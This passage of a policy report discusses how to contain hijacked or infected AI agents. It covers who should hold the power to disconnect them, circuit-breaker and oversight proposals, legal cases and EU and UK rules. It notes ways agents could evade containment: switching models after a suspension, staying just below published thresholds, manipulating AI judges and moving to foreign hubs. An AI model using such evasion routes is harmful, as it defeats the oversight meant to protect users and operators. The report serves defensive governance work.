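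Cosmic's software chooses a substitute model from the same provider. That was enough in June, but it would not help in an outage of all the provider's models. Staying with the same provider is safer in one respect, because an agent whose account the provider has suspended cannot get around the suspension by switching models.

If everyone chooses the same backup, it can also become a new shared weakness. Most of the work in Hua's sample moved to Opus 4.8 within days. A fault in Opus during those weeks would have affected both the developers who had just switched to it and those already using it.

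Providers could make switching safer by telling the agent's software why they cut the agent off. The error message in June correctly told callers to use another model, but after a suspected infection, the message could tell the software to stop the agent and alert its owner. An owner whose agent had been hijacked would have good reason to follow that instruction, though an attacker who controlled the software could ignore it.

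Owners might also ignore the message if most suspensions were mistakes. In the first example, ten of every eleven flagged agents were healthy, so an owner who always switched to a backup would usually be right, but the few infected agents would switch too. Owners would have less reason to switch if the hub only stopped the agent from spending during the check and let it keep working.

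## Who should hold the power to disconnect, and under what rules?

Private companies hold most of the power to disconnect AI agents today, and they are usually the only ones who can act in time. But a company may use that power against a competitor, and it rarely compensates others for the harm they suffer when it disconnects too many agents or too few. A sensible rule would let the operator disconnect agents briefly in an emergency and have someone else decide whether they stay disconnected.

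### Four possible holders

The case for giving private operators this power is that they can act quickly and know their own services. A marketplace or model provider already sees part of what agents do and can write software that disconnects one within seconds. Its customers have accepted its terms, so it needs no new law. Customers who dislike how it uses its power can also leave, although those of the largest hubs, such as banks that rely on DTCC, have almost nowhere else to go. But the people an infected agent would harm have no contract with the operator and no say in whether it acts.

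An industry body could work like a clearing house. Hubs and large agent companies would join, pay into a common fund and agree on rules for disconnecting agents. Members would have reason to write careful rules, because any of them could be disconnected and all could lose money if a failure spread. The body could also pass a model provider's warning to a payment network.

Established companies could write rules that keep newcomers out. An AI industry body would also have less power over its members than a clearing house does, because an agent company could decline to join, while a bank can hardly trade without clearing.

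A public authority could compel companies that refuse to join any scheme. It could weigh harm to people who have signed no contract, and courts could review its decisions. Governments have already stopped AI services. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over its handling of personal data. The US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable from everyone. Neither case involved a failure spreading among agents, and both cut off harmless users along with any dangerous ones. An authority also sees little of the traffic, so it would usually learn of an outbreak from the companies.

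The power to disconnect could also be spread among the participants, with no central hub. Each would check the agents it meets and refuse those it distrusts, so there would be no single off switch for an intruder to seize. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue for decentralised control in finance. They propose software that runs beside each model and acts within milliseconds, further controls at each firm, monitoring agents run by regulators, and independent auditors. The regulators' agents would receive anonymised data from many firms. Anonymising the data protects business secrets, but a regulator who spots a suspicious pattern may have to ask each firm which agent is behind it.

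Distributed control is weakest at spreading warnings. Reid and colleagues explain that nobody can reliably announce that a credential is no longer valid without a central provider in touch with everyone who might check it. Current systems get around this by making credentials expire quickly. If they lasted 15 minutes and no infected agent could renew, even the fast spread in the earlier example would die out. But every agent would have to renew 96 times a day, and the service that approved the renewals would itself be a hub.

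### What the existing proposals leave open

Two papers by overlapping teams at Google DeepMind describe how oversight of agents might work. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a future in which many specialised agents can together do what no single agent can. They propose that these agents trade inside a controlled market, with guarded connections to the open internet and the real financial system.

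Circuit breakers in this market would respond to events such as a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of computing power, or a burst of newly made tools. The mildest response would be to raise the cost of transactions or limit requests for particular fast-moving agents. The strongest would be to pause all non-essential activity.

Agents would also have to deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. The owner of a hijacked agent might lose the bond if the overseer counted poor security as negligence. The paper also warns that attackers could manipulate AI judges, so an owner would want a way to challenge the verdict.

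*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tiers of oversight. AI overseers would enforce simple rules and flag suspicious activity. Automated adjudicators would place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while they collected evidence. Human experts would decide only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. This order suits containment because the hold takes effect before any human review. The paper does not settle who is liable when an agent causes harm, but argues that tamper-proof records would make liability easier to determine.

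Reid and colleagues suggest similar circuit breakers for marketplaces and pay more attention to disputes. Members would agree in advance on arbitrators, standards of evidence and periods in which they could cancel important deals, and they would have to report incidents to each other. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that arbitration works only at human speed.

| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | How activity resumes |
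|---|---|---|---|
| *Distributional AGI Safety* | Unusual activity, measured against hidden thresholds | Automated systems and certified human overseers | After somebody has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it |
| *Virtual Agent Economies* | Signs of fraud, manipulation or wider risk | AI overseers, automated adjudicators, then human experts | After a review, with no stated time limit |
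| Reid and colleagues | Overuse of shared resources, or agents acting in step | The marketplace, under rules that members accept | After checks or a dispute process, with no stated test of recovery |

None of the proposals gives numerical thresholds for its triggers. That is reasonable, since activity that is normal on a trading platform could signal an emergency in a shared document. The lack of a clear authority to disconnect agents is a more serious gap. *Distributional AGI Safety* assumes a central directory that ties every agent to a verified legal owner, so that the market can revoke any agent's identity. The open internet has no such directory. The paper also recognises that people or agents could capture the central infrastructure and use it as a weapon. It calls for accountable overseers but does not say who would appoint or remove them.

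Operators of different platforms have no forum for coordinating a joint response. Reid and colleagues note that the parts of one already exist. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, software registries can withdraw packages, and computer emergency response teams coordinate work on ordinary security incidents. But no standards body has brought the operators together to combine these parts, and operators have no clear legal protection if they act jointly. Competing hubs might also face a competition-law complaint if they all refused to serve the same company.

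*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which came out of a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, lists as open research questions who has the authority to suspend or revoke an agent's approval, and what evidence should be enough to restore it.

### Why an operator may act too little or too much

An operator's profit is a poor guide to whether it should disconnect an agent. In the earlier false-alarm example, most flagged agents were healthy. Suppose the operator also loses $10 in fees for each agent it disconnects.

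If the failure is spreading and each compromised agent would cause $1,500 of harm, disconnecting the flagged agents is worthwhile even though some are flagged by mistake. But the operator loses $10 per disconnection, so it may prefer to wait.

Suppose instead that the failure is not spreading, each compromised agent would cause only $300 of harm, and the flagged agents belong to a competitor. Mistaken disconnections would then cost more than correct ones save, so the operator should leave the agents connected. But if the operator earns $20 in sales for each agent it removes, it gains $10 per agent after the lost fees. Fines for inaction would help in the first case, but here they would strengthen the operator's incentive to disconnect.

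Reputation may correct some of this, since customers will avoid a marketplace full of hijacked agents. However, careful checks make a service slower and more expensive. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that safer agents could lose business to agents that skip such checks, and suggests safety certificates that would let the safer agents charge more. Hubs face the same pressure to skip checks.

Legal responsibility can also discourage an operator from monitoring for infections. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors thoroughly collects evidence of what it knew, while one that monitors little can plead ignorance. If the information tends to arrive too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish blame, companies will prefer not to have it. A law that punished hubs only for infections they had noticed would favor those that monitored least. It would work better if it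 also required a minimum level of monitoring.

### Amazon's attempt to shut out Perplexity

The best-documented dispute over access concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued, alleging that Perplexity disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and sales of extras, according to the law firm Jones Day in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

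Both sides could be right. Requiring agents to identify themselves has a security purpose, because a marketplace cannot quarantine an agent it mistakes for a person. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out, because a shopper who sends an agent may never see its advertisements.

In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems. She found strong evidence that it had broken federal and California hacking laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. An appeals court put the order on hold and then overturned it on 4 August. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the result depended on who was "accessing" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's agent, Comet, runs on the shopper's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never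 contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon's site, using the assistant as a tool.

The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its decision in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court, so the appeals ruling is not a final judgement on all of Amazon's claims.

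The ruling does not require Amazon to allow Comet. Amazon can still set terms of service and presumably suspend customers who break them, but it has lost, for now, a way to use hacking law to make the developer stop. That matters for containment because a fault in Comet could affect all its users at once, while Amazon would have to find and suspend them account by account. The court's reasoning also depends on where the software runs, so the result might be different for an agent that logged in to Amazon from its developer's own servers.

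Anthropic's limits on outside agent tools had less to do with security. In April 2026 it stopped covering tools such as OpenClaw under its flat-rate subscriptions, saying the plans were not designed for such heavy use. Subscribers could keep using the tools if they paid by usage. Paying more does not make an infected agent safer, so the limit was mainly commercial. A company may have good reasons to charge heavy users more, but it should not be able to claim the legal protection of an emergency power for doing so.

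A reviewer could separate the two kinds of reason by asking whether the operator applies the same rule to its own agents, and whether a competitor can return by fixing the fault. A marketplace that required all agents, including its own, to identify themselves would pass this test, but one that excluded a rival's agent no matter what the rival changed would fail.

### The law in late 2026

The main EU and UK rules require some AI and cloud companies to report problems and manage risks, but they don't set out a procedure for a hub to quarantine somebody else's agent.

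Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which in practice means the most capable models. They must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Because these rules concern models and their developers, a marketplace that discovers infected agents has no duty to report them under Article 55 unless it also develops such a model.

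Article 26(5) comes closer to quarantine. Reed and colleagues read it as placing an absolute duty on organisations to suspend their use of a high-risk AI system when they have reason to think a risk exists. But the duty falls on the organisation using the system, so it gives a hub no authority over other people's agents. Most shopping and coding agents would probably not count as high-risk. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so the duty may not yet bind anyone.

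Financial regulators have a more direct power under DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. They oversee technology suppliers they have designated as critical to finance. If such a supplier does not deal with a serious risk, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service. The supplier first has 60 days to respond to the regulators' recommendations, so the power can be used against an uncooperative supplier but is too slow to stop a spreading infection. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list of critical suppliers includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

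The UK's similar regime is newer. Its first four "critical third parties", Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, came under financial oversight on 13 July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). The Treasury named five more suppliers in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them jointly.

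Reed and colleagues expect the UK regime to work mainly by requiring the suppliers to manage their risks much as regulated financial firms do. Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. The regime could therefore make a hub less likely to break down, but it does not settle when a cloud host may cut off a bank's agent, or what the bank can do if the host makes a mistake.

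### Rules that leave time to act

Minimum rules for central operators could include published triggers, emergency orders that soon expire, notice to the owner, a right of appeal, outside review, and legal protection for operators who act in good faith. Most of these safeguards take hours or days. If each infected agent infects two others an hour, an operator that catches every case must disconnect each one in under 30 minutes to keep the average number of new infections per case below one. Giving owners an hour's warning first would raise that average to at least two.

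The safeguards can still work if most of them apply after the initial disconnection. The times below are illustrative, and a service with slower agents could allow more time.

| Time after the alarm | What happens |
|---|---|
| Seconds | Software holds the agent's payments and messages, or disconnects it |
| Minutes | The operator tells the owner what it cut and why |
| Within 24 hours | A person confirms, narrows or ends the hold |
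| Within three days | Somebody outside the company decides any appeal |
| Every three months | An auditor checks a sample of the operator's decisions |

Published triggers are the hardest to reconcile with security. Both *Distributional AGI Safety* and Reid and colleagues recommend that operators hide them so that agents can't stay just below the limit. If an operator announces that it will suspend any agent that contacts 100 strangers in an hour, an attacker will contact 99. But owners cannot follow a secret rule, and an operator can easily use one to single out a rival. An operator could publish the kinds of conduct that lead to a hold and the evidence it needs, and show the exact thresholds only to the auditor.

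Short emergency orders need enough people to review them. The detector in the false-alarm example flagged about 1,100 agents. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 183 hours, so finishing within a day would require 23 people working eight-hour shifts. If unreviewed holds expired, an attacker could set off thousands of false alarms and wait for the infected agents to be released. If holds lasted until review, healthy agents could remain quarantined for weeks. A compromise would be to let an unreviewed agent read and draft again after 24 hours, but not make payments or send messages.

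The operator should notify the owner through a contact the owner registered beforehand, because a hijacked agent may be able to read its owner's email. The operator should also explain which evidence led to the hold, though it may need to leave out details that would help an attacker.

Appeals need a limit too. On a service like Moltbook, where one person can create dozens of agents, an attacker could overwhelm reviewers with appeals. Allowing one appeal per verified owner would prevent this, but the operator would need to know who the owners are. If the operator competes with the owner, an outsider should also conduct the 24-hour review, because a wrongful three-day hold during a busy sale could cause most of the damage a rival would want.

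An auditor could then look for patterns that no single appeal would show, such as how many holds were mistakes and whether the operator held competitors' agents more often than its own for the same conduct. The auditor would need records that the operator cannot secretly alter. Reid and colleagues suggest shared logs that reveal tampering, in which each participant signs the entries for its own agents. A signature does not prove that an entry is true, but it stops the participant from later denying that it made the entry.

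The operator could also publish yearly totals without revealing its defences. DTCC's confidentiality rule makes even this kind of check difficult for outsiders.

If owners can sue an operator for a mistaken hold but nobody can sue it for waiting, it will tend to wait. Complete legal protection, however, would remove much of its reason to be careful. The law could protect an operator for the first 24 hours of a hold if it followed its published procedure, told the owner promptly and kept the evidence. After that, protection would depend on the review. Protection would not apply to a hold that the operator used as a pretext in a commercial dispute.

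Owners of healthy agents would still lose money during a protected hold, but a common fund could compensate them. In the false-alarm example, paying $100 to each of the 1,000 wrongly held owners would cost $100,000, or ten cents for each of the service's million agents. If the operator had to pay into the fund for each mistake, it would have a reason to improve its detector.

These rules work best at one hub, but many infected agents will have access to several. An industry body could set a common format for alerts and pass them between hubs. Each hub should decide for itself whether to disconnect an agent, because otherwise a single false alarm could cut the agent off everywhere within seconds. A hub that received an alert might automatically hold the agent's next payment, but disconnect the agent only if it found evidence of its own.

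Some hubs will ignore the alerts, perhaps because infected agents bring in revenue. Only a public authority could compel them to disconnect the agents. It could decide in advance which official may issue an order, how long the order lasts and which court can review it. Its orders would bind only hubs within its jurisdiction, so a hub abroad could keep serving the agents unless its own government acted. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for international agreements to close such safe havens.
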